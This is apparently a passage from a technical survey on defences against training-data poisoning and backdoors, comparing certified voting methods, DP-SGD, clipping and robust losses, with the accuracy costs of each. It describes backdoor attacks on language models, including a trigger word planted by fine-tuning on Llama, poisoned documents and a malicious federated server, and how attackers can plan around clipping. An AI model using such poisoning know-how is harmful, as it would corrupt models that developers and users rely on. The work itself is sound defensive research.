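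With Gaussian noise in both places, the total shift is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two shifts. In the worked case, the 90% share can tolerate a total shift of 1.28 standard deviations. A trigger half as long as the standard deviation of the input noise leaves √(1.28² − 0.5²) = 1.18 for poisoning, which lowers k from 35 to 32. A trigger as long as the standard deviation lowers k to 22. Their formula for partitioning also allows input noise, and with 100 parts and a 90% share, the shorter trigger lowers k from 40 to about 30. These figures again assume the share stays at 90%, although noisy inputs usually reduce it.

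Joint certificates of this kind suit faint triggers. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning a three-by-three-pixel patch from black to white changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 3. Input noise strong enough to hide that change would also make a handwritten digit hard to read.

### Small samples with noise on the data

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, randomise the training data instead of the gradients. Each model trains on a small random sample, with noise added to the images and sometimes to the labels. The sample often misses the poisoned examples, and the noise partly hides any that it includes. Their method can account for how many training examples the attacker can alter, how much the attacker can change each training image and the test image, and whether the attacker can change labels.

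Suppose an attacker alters 600 of 60,000 images, adding to each a change of length at most 1, and every model trains on 50 images drawn at random. A sample contains no altered image 60.5% of the time. Without noise, any model trained on an altered image could vote as the attacker wishes, so the winner's share could fall by up to 39.5 percentage points. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on every pixel, a sample with one altered image looks much like its clean counterpart, and the largest possible fall is 28.5 points. A two-class prediction with an 80% share then qualifies for a certificate, whereas without noise it would need a share above 89.5%. The noise therefore helps in this example if it lowers the winner's share by less than 11 points.

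This advantage was easily lost in experiments. On MNIST, Rose and Oprea's method certified robustness to substantially more poisoning than sampling alone when an attacker could change each image by a distance of 1, but almost no more when the distance was 2. Adding noise to the labels helped only in two-class problems. A label carries all the supervision for its example, so randomising it does more damage than adding noise to an image.

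Their strongest comparison is on backdoors in a version of MNIST that contains only 1s and 7s. The attacker could alter 2% of the training images, or about 260 of 13,007, and could move each of them and the test image by a length of 1. Certified accuracy stayed above 45%. An older method called RAB, which adds noise to the whole training set without sampling, had no useful certified accuracy once the poisoned share passed 0.5%. The result is a large improvement over RAB, but 45% is not yet useful protection, because a program that answers 7 for every image has a certified accuracy of about 50% on this task, however many training images are poisoned.

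### Bounding the parameters of a single model

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) bounds the parameters that training can reach, so its certificate applies to one trained model and doesn't need a vote. In outline, the method tracks a range for every parameter instead of a single value. At each step, it computes the smallest and largest update that any permitted poisoning could cause and widens the ranges accordingly. If every parameter setting within the final ranges gives the same answer for a test input, no permitted attack can change that answer.

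Simple ranges grow even when the true uncertainty shrinks. Take a model with one parameter θ, a loss of θ²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies θ by 0.9, so a value between −1 and 1 ends up within about 0.005 of zero after 50 steps. A program that bounds θ and its gradient separately doesn't use the fact that the gradient equals θ. In the first step it subtracts a range of ±0.1 from a range of ±1 and gets ±1.1, and after 50 steps it reaches about ±117. Such ranges are valid but too wide to prove anything about the prediction. Tighter methods track more of these relationships but take more computation. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for exact answers, using a kind of search whose running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

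This approach is attractive for a developer who wants to deploy an ordinary model. However, the widening ranges are a serious obstacle in long training runs of large networks. The vote-based methods avoid this problem by treating the network as a black box.

### The cost of the votes

Partitioning takes less compute to train than the other voting methods, because it divides one dataset among its N models. One pass by all of them processes each example once, as a pass by a single ordinary model would. Levine and Feizi used Network-in-Network, a small image classifier. Their 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 1.5 minutes each to train on one GPU, or 75 minutes in total. Their 3,000 MNIST models took 0.27 minutes each, or 13.5 hours in total, though a developer can train them in parallel.

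Private ensembles multiply the computation needed for training, since every model trains on the full dataset. Saxena and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on a single A100 GPU. They averaged over 50 altered copies of each image to improve accuracy. With these copies, eight passes over 50,000 images require 20 million gradient computations for one model and 20 billion for an ensemble of 1,000. They call the overhead non-trivial but note that a developer can do the certification in advance and in parallel.

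Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Each model is quick to train because its sample is small, but they acknowledge that the number of models is still a limitation.

Saxena and colleagues also began from a network that others had pretrained on ImageNet, a large public set of photographs. Their certificates cover changes to the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training images and assume that the pretrained network is clean. Developers who fine-tune a language model would likewise have a certificate for the fine-tuning data but none for the web text used in pretraining. Extending the vote to pretraining would mean training the model hundreds of times, and even the smallest model in the experiment with 250 poisoned documents was about 50 times the size of ResNet18.

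## Whether the protection comes from privacy or from clipping

A developer who can't train hundreds of models and have them vote can still train one model with DP-SGD, which resisted poisoning better than ordinary training did in several experiments. But the usual argument for expecting this resistance has a gap, and much of the measured protection seems to come from clipping, which gives no privacy guarantee on its own.

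### The missing step in the argument

The case for private training as a defence usually goes like this:

1. Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one training example.
2. Group privacy extends the limit to k changed examples.
3. An attacker who poisons a dataset changes k examples.
4. So a privately trained model is safer against poisoning than an ordinary one.

The first three statements are true, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Oprea and Jagielski (2021) point out in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that Ma and colleagues' theorem compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data. A developer deciding whether to adopt private training needs a comparison with an ordinary model, which the first three statements don't include.

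Suppose poisoning raises an ordinary model's loss on an image from 0.1 to 0.5, and a private model's loss on the same image from 1.0 to 1.2. In a two-class problem, the ordinary model still classifies the image correctly after the attack, giving the right answer a probability of 61%. The private model gets the image wrong with or without the attack, giving the right answer a probability of 37% before it and 30% after. Yet the private model looks far more stable when judged by the ratio of the losses, because the attack multiplied its loss by only 1.2 and the ordinary model's by five.

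Oprea and Jagielski accept that the theorem is useful when a developer must train privately anyway, perhaps because of regulation, and wants to know how robust the model will be.

Even if a model trained with DP-SGD did resist poisoning better than an ordinary one, the reason might be clipping rather than privacy. One can find out by testing each without the other, as Oprea and Jagielski did.

### Vulnerability and friendly fire

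Their first measure, vulnerability, compares three losses on the input that the attacker has targeted. Write a for the ordinary model's loss after clean training, b for its loss after poisoned training, and d for the defended model's loss after poisoned training. Then

vulnerability = (d − a) / (b − a)

This ratio is 0 if the defence brings the loss back to a, and 1 if the defence makes no difference. If it is above 1, the developer would have done better with no defence. In the example above, it is 1.1/0.4, or 2.75. Of the 1.1, 0.9 comes from the private model's own error and not from the attack.

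Friendly fire is the probability that the defence raises the loss on a given input by more than T. It captures harm to inputs the attacker never targeted, such as the rare bird in the earlier example of robust losses.

The attack was very simple. To make a model misread one test image, Oprea and Jagielski replaced five training examples with copies of that image under the wrong label. The models were linear classifiers that told handwritten 3s from 5s. Each attack had a single target, and the researchers repeated the training many times to average out the randomness. (The main text gives the number of targets as 100 and the appendix gives it as 20.)

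They tested privacy without clipping by using objective perturbation, one of the two methods that Ma and colleagues had attacked. Objective perturbation approaches ordinary training as ε grows, so the difference between it and ordinary training should show the effect of privacy. They tested clipping without privacy by running DP-SGD with the noise set to zero. The table gives the quartiles of vulnerability across the targets.

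| Defence | Accuracy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 91.4% | 10.41 | 27.28 | 88.02 |
| Private, ε = 1 | 94.9% | 9.14 | 16.52 | 57.76 |
| Private, ε = 2 | 97.2% | 7.07 | 9.23 | 41.87 |
| Clipping, C = 0.05 | 88.0% | 1.09 | 5.67 | 21.06 |
| Clipping, C = 0.1 | 93.0% | 0.01 | 1.95 | 5.00 |
| Clipping, C = 0.2 | 94.7% | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2.08 |
| Clipping, C = 0.4 | 95.3% | −0.57 | 0.94 | 3.50 |

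Private training made the models more vulnerable at every ε, and more so when privacy was stricter. Stricter privacy also caused more friendly fire. At ε = 0.5, the median input had a 37% chance of a loss at least 0.1 higher, compared with 19% at ε = 2. Clipping did much better, removing about three quarters of the attack's effect on the median target at C = 0.2. A negative value means that the loss ended up below that of an ordinary model trained on clean data.

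A second experiment helps explain the private results. The researchers measured how much one poisoned example hurt the ordinary model's prediction for each target, and how often private models classified the same target correctly. The correlation was −0.83 on the digits and −0.96 on artificial data. So the inputs whose predictions an attacker can most easily change are also the ones that private training most often gets wrong. If an input has little support in the training data, a few poisoned examples or a little noise can outweigh that support.

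### How much a small linear test can show

Vulnerability is a ratio, so a median of 27 may reflect a tiny denominator rather than a large loss. Five copies of an image do little to an ordinary model with thousands of training examples. If they raise its loss from 0.010 to 0.020, a private model with a loss of 0.283 has a vulnerability of 27.3 but still gives the right answer a probability of 75%. The table shows that objective perturbation left the targets with higher losses than no defence would have, but not how often the attacker succeeded.

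The evidence for clipping is also weaker than the medians suggest. Clipping beat ordinary training on 45% of targets at C = 0.1, 60% at C = 0.2 and 50% at C = 0.4. If there were 20 targets, as the appendix states, 60% is 12 targets, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Even at the best setting, a quarter of the targets were more than twice as vulnerable as they were without clipping.

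The experiments also did not test DP-SGD with its noise included. They compared a private method that doesn't clip with a clipping method that isn't private, and the baselines differed, with ordinary models 100% accurate in the first test and 95.7% accurate in the second. The experiments do show that a method can satisfy differential privacy and still be a poor defence. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that earlier successes of DP-SGD probably came from clipping, but they allow that large neural networks may behave differently from linear models.

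### Poisoned gradients and clean ones

They had in mind mainly the successes reported by Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. This work started from gradients instead of privacy. The researchers trained models on a mix of clean and poisoned small pictures of clothing, and compared the average gradients of the two groups throughout training.

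When the poison was a blend of a coat and a dress labelled "dress", its gradients were longer than the clean ones and tended to point the opposite way. The gap in length was larger when the model had already learned the clean data, as in the worked batch of 99 clean examples and one poisoned one. The gradients from a backdoor patch also stood out at first, but the differences faded as the model learned the patch, and by the end of training little difference remained for a clipping rule to act on.

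Hong and colleagues proposed that a defence should limit the length of poisoned gradients and keep them from pointing in an unusual direction. They used DP-SGD as a ready-made tool for this and didn't calculate ε, which would have been meaningless in many of their runs. With a noise multiplier of 0.01, a full-length gradient shifts the sum at a single step by 100 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the noise hides almost nothing. Any protection at such settings must come from something other than the privacy guarantee.

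### One poisoned example or several

Their main targeted attack altered a single training example, kept its correct label, and aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen test input. The model first trained on clean data, then retrained with the poisoned example included. On shopping records in 100 classes, the attack worked on 46.6% of targets against an ordinary linear model. Clipping at C = 0.1 cut this to 9.3% and lowered the model's accuracy by less than a tenth. On the clothing pictures, the attack had a 1.3% success rate against a small neural network trained with clipping at C = 1, which lowered accuracy by 4%.

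Defending against the attack was harder on CIFAR-10. Clipping alone reduced the attack's success from 50% to 21%, but the model lost almost half of its accuracy. A setting with a noise multiplier of 0.4 gave about the same protection and reduced accuracy by 15%, so adding noise doesn't always lower accuracy more than clipping alone.

With several poisoned records per target, clipping no longer prevented the attack. The attack on the linear model succeeded at least 94.7% of the time at every clipping norm, although the average number of poisoned records needed rose from 1.08 at C = 8 to 5.43 at C = 0.1. This is expected from the cap of kC/B on each update, because the attacker can make up for a smaller C with a larger k.

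Noise reduced the attack's success rate to 7.1% for the linear model and zero for a neural network. But these models lost 75% and 61% of their accuracy, which left them of little use. Hong and colleagues explain that clean gradients shrink during training while the noise stays the same size. They suggest scaling the noise to the recent average gradient, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

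They also applied clipping and light noise to only one of the two training stages. The last column gives the average number of poisoned records per successful attack.

| Stage with clipping and noise | Success with one poisoned record | Success with several | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.6% | 100% | 1.79 |
| Retraining only | 17.8% | 61.6% | 2.47 |
| First stage only | 16.7% | 100% | 3.47 |

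Neither explanation fits the last row well. The poison arrived during retraining, when the program neither clipped gradients nor added noise, yet the one-record attack succeeded much less often. The protection must have come from the state of the model after the first stage. Hong and colleagues suggest, based on a small two-dimensional example, that DP-SGD leaves a model more confident near its decision boundary, so an attacker has to move the parameters further. This is only a guess, but it shows that there may be explanations other than privacy and clipping.

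### An attack made of identical images

Hong and colleagues also tested attacks on overall accuracy, using a linear classifier for coats and dresses. One attack flipped labels at random, which is closer to random label noise than to a clever adversary. With flipped examples equal to 40% of the clean data, the ordinary model lost 2.8% of its accuracy and a model trained with clipping at C = 4 lost 1.1%. Adding noise to the clipped gradients made the drop slightly larger. Menon and colleagues had found that clipping usually hurt under random label noise, but they clipped the average gradient of each batch rather than each example's gradient.

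The attack that still worked was the one Steinhardt and colleagues published in 2017. At the same 40%, it lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 17.8%, and clipping at C = 2 increased the drop to 21.7%. Neither larger clipping norms nor noise helped.

The reason is that the 4,320 planted images were copies of just three originals, with 3,970 copies of one coat and 350 of two dresses. The model soon fitted them, reaching over 90% accuracy on the poison but less than 80% on the clean images. Under random flipping, accuracy was less than 30% on the poison and more than 80% on the clean images. Clipping has little effect on most well-fitted examples, and here the examples the model fitted badly were the clean ones.

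Hong and colleagues reasonably call this attack unrealistic. A program that deletes exact duplicates would remove nearly all of the poisoned images. But the attack succeeded because those images all pushed the model in the same direction, and poisoned images don't have to be identical to do that.

### Backdoors, divided data and noisy labels

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, compared four differentially private methods as defences against a conventional backdoor, a small patch that makes the model mistake one class for another. On CIFAR-10, they trained only the final layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet. Without a defence, the model was 91.2% accurate and the backdoor worked 98.1% of the time.

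The four methods were DP-SGD, PATE, ALIBI and LP-2ST. PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, then uses their votes, with noise added, to label examples for a "student" model. ALIBI and LP-2ST offer label privacy, a weaker guarantee that covers changes to an example's label but not to its input. They add noise to the labels, which should also weaken the association between a trigger and the attacker's chosen answer.

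In the strongest attack, where half of one class carried the patch, more noise in DP-SGD lowered both the backdoor's success and the model's accuracy, at rates that depended on the optimiser and the learning rate. A smaller clipping norm didn't always help, and with a low learning rate and heavy noise it could strengthen the backdoor. Razmi and colleagues suspect that such a model barely learns the ordinary images but still picks up a conspicuous, recurring patch.

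They also looked for the weakest privacy guarantee that kept the backdoor's success rate at 1% or less when the patch appeared on a tenth of the class's images (about 500).

| Method | Largest ε that stopped the backdoor | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7% | 140 s |
| PATE | no noise needed | 85.0% | 220 s |
| ALIBI (labels only) | 2 | 89.5% | 59 s |
| LP-2ST (labels only) | 0.9 | 79.9% | 58 s |

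These ε values aren't comparable, because label privacy is a weaker guarantee. For DP-SGD with ε = 2, group privacy for k = 500 examples allows the probability of an outcome to rise by a factor of e^1000. This bound is too loose to rule out a successful backdoor, so the privacy guarantee can't explain why the backdoor failed.

PATE can also protect against poisoning without being private. In the comparison at full attack strength, the best result of any method came from PATE with its noise turned off, which removes its privacy guarantee. The protection came from dividing the data among 200 teachers and keeping only the examples on which a large majority of them agreed. This is similar to the vote in Deep Partition Aggregation. Raising the required majority reduced the backdoor's success with little loss of accuracy, while adding enough noise to do the same lowered accuracy a lot.

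Noise plays a larger role in other experiments. In 2021, Borgnia and colleagues proposed DP-InstaHide, which mixes training images together and adds noise to the pixels. They reported good protection with a small loss of accuracy, without clipping any gradients. "Witches' Brew" (2020) introduced a targeted attack that keeps every label correct, and found that DP-SGD helped against it only with a substantial loss of accuracy.

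Private training seemed to reduce accuracy less in text classification. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* that it greatly reduced backdoor attacks, and sometimes eliminated them, with only a small loss of accuracy. They too described private training as a way of shaping gradients.

### A test on a language model

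In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested DP-SGD on Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model with three billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using 67,349 training records and updating only a small set of added parameters. The backdoor's trigger was a nonsense word meant to make the model give the attacker's label. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, averaged over five runs.

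| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training made a nearly perfect backdoor nearly useless when there were 67 poisoned records, but it gave no protection when there were 3,367. Testing only one of these counts would therefore have given a misleading picture of the defence. Accuracy on clean sentences fell from about 96% without a defence to around 94% at ε = 8 and between 88% and 90% at ε = 1.

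Waheed and colleagues argue that this pattern follows from group privacy, since protection fades as k grows. Group privacy does predict that decline, but its bound is far too loose to explain the pattern. At ε = 1 and k = 67, the guarantee allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of e^67, or about 10²⁹. Their other explanation is better, that clipping and noise can suppress a few dozen outliers but not thousands of records whose gradients share a direction.

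The choice of ε also made little difference to the backdoor's success. Going from ε = 8 to ε = 1 requires much more noise. With 67 poisoned records, it lowered accuracy by about four points but the backdoor's success by less than two. With 673 poisoned records, the 4.5-point difference in the backdoor's success is within the variation between runs. These results would be expected if most of the protection came from clipping, but the comparison has no run with clipping alone, so it can't confirm this.

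ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model rates as unlikely in context, did better than DP-SGD against this backdoor at high poison counts. It kept the attack's success rate to about 8% at every poison count and lowered accuracy by about two points. The trigger was a nonsense word, which is easy for such a filter to spot. An ordinary phrase would be harder for ONION to catch, but not obviously harder for DP-SGD to defend against.

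The test covers fine-tuning for binary classification. It doesn't show how well DP-SGD would protect a model during pretraining, or against a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish or run a command.

### Noise in federated learning

In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals send a server their updates instead of their data, and clipping usually limits a client's whole update rather than the effect of one example. Sun and colleagues found in 2019 that adding noise in this setting gave more protection than clipping alone. Oprea and Jagielski acknowledge this result. They caution that such effects are hard to judge from a few runs, but also suggest that noise may change how a network trains in ways the privacy guarantee doesn't describe. Naseri and colleagues reported in 2022 that backdoors became less effective whether the clients or the server added the noise, though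 the two methods reduced accuracy by different amounts.

Neither version helps if the server is the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that reconstructs clients' text from their updates and uses it to plant a backdoor in a question-answering language model. Clipping and light noise made the reconstruction less accurate and the model noticeably worse, but the backdoor survived. The noise was too light to count as a serious privacy defence, and a server that controls the model is a different threat from an attacker who controls k examples. Still, the result suggests that a little noise is not a general remedy.

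### Attacks that allow for clipping

Most of these experiments used attacks that were either very simple or designed for ordinary training. In the standard threat model, the attacker knows about the defence and can plan for it. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) showed that planning for the defence makes a difference.

They wanted to measure how much privacy DP-SGD actually gives. If poisoned data noticeably change the model, then training has revealed something about the data, and group privacy converts the size of the change into a lower bound on ε. They trained hundreds of models with and without up to eight poisoned examples and checked how reliably they could tell the two sets of models apart.

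An ordinary backdoor was hard to detect once training included clipping, even with no noise, because the backdoor depended on large gradients, which clipping shortens. On two classes of clothing pictures, it showed only that ε was at least 0.11, when the true value without noise is infinite. Jagielski and colleagues then designed poison that didn't need large gradients. On the clothing pictures, the new poison gave lower bounds on ε that were almost four times as high on average as the ordinary backdoor's. It also gave a measurable lower bound on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary backdoor had given none.

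These results measure how detectable the poison's effect is, and an attacker needs much more than a detectable effect to make the model give a wrong answer. But they show that a defence can look strong because it was tested against the wrong attack. A developer who adds clipping and sees an old backdoor fail has learned only that this backdoor relied on large gradients.

The same measurements also bear on whether clipping or noise matters more. In a small neural network with no noise and ordinary random starting parameters, the lower limit on ε was 0.10 at C = 0.5, 0.42 at C = 1 and 0.79 at C = 2. None of these settings has a formal privacy guarantee, yet the detectable effect of the poison varied about eightfold. When every run started from the same parameters, the limit reached 4.54 at all three clipping norms, the highest value the experiment could register, because even a small shift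 was easy to detect without noise or a random start. Clipping therefore made the effect smaller, and the random start helped to hide what remained.

Unlike clipping, the privacy guarantee holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, although only for small k and small ε. It also seems to understate the protection. For a neural network trained on the shopping records with a guarantee of ε = 4, the best attack showed only that ε was at least 0.46. The true value lies somewhere between the two, and better attacks could still raise the lower bound towards 4.

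A developer has to rely on experiments to judge any protection beyond the guarantee. A convincing experiment would need an ordinary model trained on the same poison, a run with clipping alone, several values of k, and an attacker who knows the clipping norm. Hong and colleagues had the first three. Jagielski and colleagues had an attacker who accounted for clipping, but they measured detection rather than wrong answers. The language model test varied k and included an ordinary model, but its attacker did not try to get around the clipping.

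## The cost in accuracy and the loss of rare cases

Limiting the influence of any one example also limits what a model learns from honest data. For differentially private training, researchers can measure the drop in accuracy by training the same network with and without privacy. The drop ranges from about two percentage points to more than half of the model's accuracy, depending largely on how much public data the developer starts from. Average accuracy does not show that most of the drop occurs on cases that appear only a few times in the training data.

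### Image classifiers

The norm of the noise in DP-SGD grows with the number of parameters, so several researchers had expected large networks to do badly under private training. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) showed in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* that a well-tuned large network could do better than the small ones then in use. Trained from scratch, their 40-layer network reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, compared with a previous best of 71.7%. The same architecture exceeds 95% with ordinary training. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a private network reached only 32.4% at ε = 8, while the same kind of network reaches about 76% with ordinary training.

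Pretraining on public images closes most of this gap. A network pretrained on ImageNet and then privately fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 reached 94.7% accuracy even at ε = 1. For ImageNet, De and colleagues pretrained on four billion labelled images from a Google collection. Private fine-tuning at ε = 8 then gave 86.7%, against 88.5% for the same network without privacy. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining images, so it doesn't protect against poison among them. The ε values also leave out the privacy lost by trying many training settings on the same data.

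In 2023 Tang and colleagues improved the results possible without public data by pretraining on synthetic images from random processes. At ε = 1, this raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy from about 60% to 72.3%.

Tests on everyday photographs may overstate how well private training works, because the public and private images look alike. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) uses medical images instead. The table gives results on EyePACS, which has 35,126 training photographs of the retina, graded for damage from diabetes. The measure is AUC, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking.

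| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, random start | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Small network on hand-designed features | 63.7 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| Wide-ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |

The pretrained network loses only 2.8 points to private training at ε = 8, but it loses 14.3 at ε = 1. These figures compare the network with a non-private version of itself and may understate the loss, because the best non-private system scores 95.1, although that system also differs in other ways. Mokhtari and colleagues found that several techniques that had helped on CIFAR-10 did little or nothing for the medical images. Berrada and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2023, with private accuracies within a few percent of the best non-private ones on four datasets, two of them medical. The size of the loss seems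 to depend heavily on which pretrained network the developer has.

### Language models

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy from the first step of pretraining. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table compares the model with Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, from 2019.

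| Test | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues describe the private model as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The loss is largest on TriviaQA, where the private model scores little more than a quarter of what the ordinary model does. TriviaQA requires the model to know a particular fact, whereas the other three tests are multiple choice, so a guess can earn points. The comparison isn't exact because the ordinary model, Gemma 3, also had a newer training recipe.

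In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles, then used a program to split each article into separate claims and check them against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. Gemma 2, which has two billion parameters but was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although Wikipedia's editors wrote the articles used for checking after GPT-2's release.

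Private fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so it can reduce accuracy less than private training from scratch. In the film-review test by Waheed and colleagues, which had only two possible answers, it lowered accuracy by about two points at ε = 8. Ramesh and colleagues set a harder task when they fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The articles on the test topics were newer than GPT-J's pretraining data, although other sources in that data could have covered some of the science topics. The table gives the percentage of correct claims.

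| Topics | Before fine-tuning | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI products and models | 32.9 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| Science | 52.1 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 56.1 |

At ε = 8, fine-tuning taught the model nothing measurable about the AI topics. The differences are small and the checking program's results matched people's judgments only moderately, but human annotators saw the same pattern. Among the better articles on AI topics, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, didn't reveal the problem and was better for the private model on many science topics, even though the ordinary model got more facts right.

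The loss of accuracy also depends on which parameters are trained. Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, compared four methods on two sizes of GPT-2. Training all the parameters, or using LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weights, best preserved performance under differentially private training. Prefix-tuning, which trains only a few vectors placed before the input at each layer, performed worst, and its results were even poorer in the larger model. Du and colleagues suggest that noise does more damage when a method depends on few parameters.

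### What larger batches and more data can do

In DP-SGD, the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B, where B is the batch size. If σ could stay the same, doubling the batch would halve this noise. But each example would then enter twice as many batches, so the same guarantee needs a larger σ. An approximation from 2019 by Bu, Dong and colleagues gives the Gaussian privacy parameter as

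μ ≈ (B/n) · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

for n training examples and T steps. Suppose a developer doubles B and keeps μ, n and T fixed. If σ was 0.6 it has to rise to 0.8, and the noise in the average gradient falls by a third. If σ was 4 it has to rise to 7.9, and the noise falls by only 1%. For large σ the formula becomes

σ/B ≈ √T/(nμ)

and the batch size no longer matters. From that point, only more data, fewer steps or a weaker guarantee can reduce the noise.

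At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, De and colleagues raised accuracy from 66.3% to 70.0% by increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096. On the smaller EyePACS dataset, Mokhtari and colleagues found no benefit from increasing it from 1,024 to 4,096, probably because the number of passes through the data was fixed, so the larger batch left too few training steps.

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size, batch size and training steps. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters, and fitted a function to predict the loss for other combinations of the three. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, while the best ordinary one has about 10 billion. A smaller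 model leaves more computation for larger batches.

Extra computation eventually brings little benefit. With 100 million training sequences and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found that this happened beyond about 10²⁰ operations. They estimate that making the best use of a billion-parameter model would require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. They based their predictions for large batches on runs with batches of 1,024, but a revised version of the method predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%.

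VaultGemma shows how much computation differentially private training can take. Its training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's chips, with about 518,000 sequences per batch. That comes to 53 trillion tokens, or about 53,000 per parameter, compared with the common rule of 20 for ordinary models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 3 × 10²³ operations, enough to train an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Comparing VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size therefore leaves out much of the extra computation.

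### The price of a bound that covers several poisoned examples

Most of these results use an ε between 1 and 8, where the privacy guarantee covers almost no poisoning. The second column below gives k, the largest number of changed examples for which the guarantee limits any increase in an outcome's probability to a factor of ten. The accuracies are the best that De and colleagues report.

| ε | k covered | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pretrained | ImageNet, pretrained |
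|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 81.4% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 73.5% | 96.1% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 65.9% | 95.4% | 85.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 56.8% | 94.7% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 4 | – | – | 83.8% |

Without public data, reducing ε from 8 to 1 lowers accuracy by almost 25 points and extends the guarantee from no examples to two. With good pretraining, the same change lowers accuracy by about two points, a much better trade-off if the developer trusts the pretraining data. By this standard, VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, while the 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues would fill at least 411 sequences.

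A guarantee that covers 250 examples requires an ε of about 0.009, far below any value in the table. In the earlier Gaussian calculation, where each example entered 1% of the batches, this meant raising σ from 4 to about 240. To keep the noise in the average gradient unchanged, a developer with 50,000 examples and batches of 500 would need three million examples and batches of 30,000, which is 60 times the data and computation. A developer who can't find the extra data has to accept 60 times the noise.

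### The price of robust losses on clean data

Robust losses add no noise, and they reduce accuracy on clean data mainly by slowing learning. A simplified calculation shows why the number of classes matters. It assumes that training changes only the score of an example's recorded label, at a rate equal to the size of the loss's gradient with respect to that score. With K classes, the probability p of that label starts at 1/K, and the table gives the time p takes to reach one half.

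| Classes | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy (q = 0.7) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 39 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 184 | 506 |

The time grows with the logarithm of K under cross-entropy, but almost in proportion to K under mean absolute error. A higher learning rate shortens all these times by the same factor, but with the robust losses the rate may have to be so high that training becomes unstable once p has risen. The delays differ in real networks, which share parameters between examples, but the pattern matches mean absolute error still failing on CIFAR-100 after 2,000 passes.

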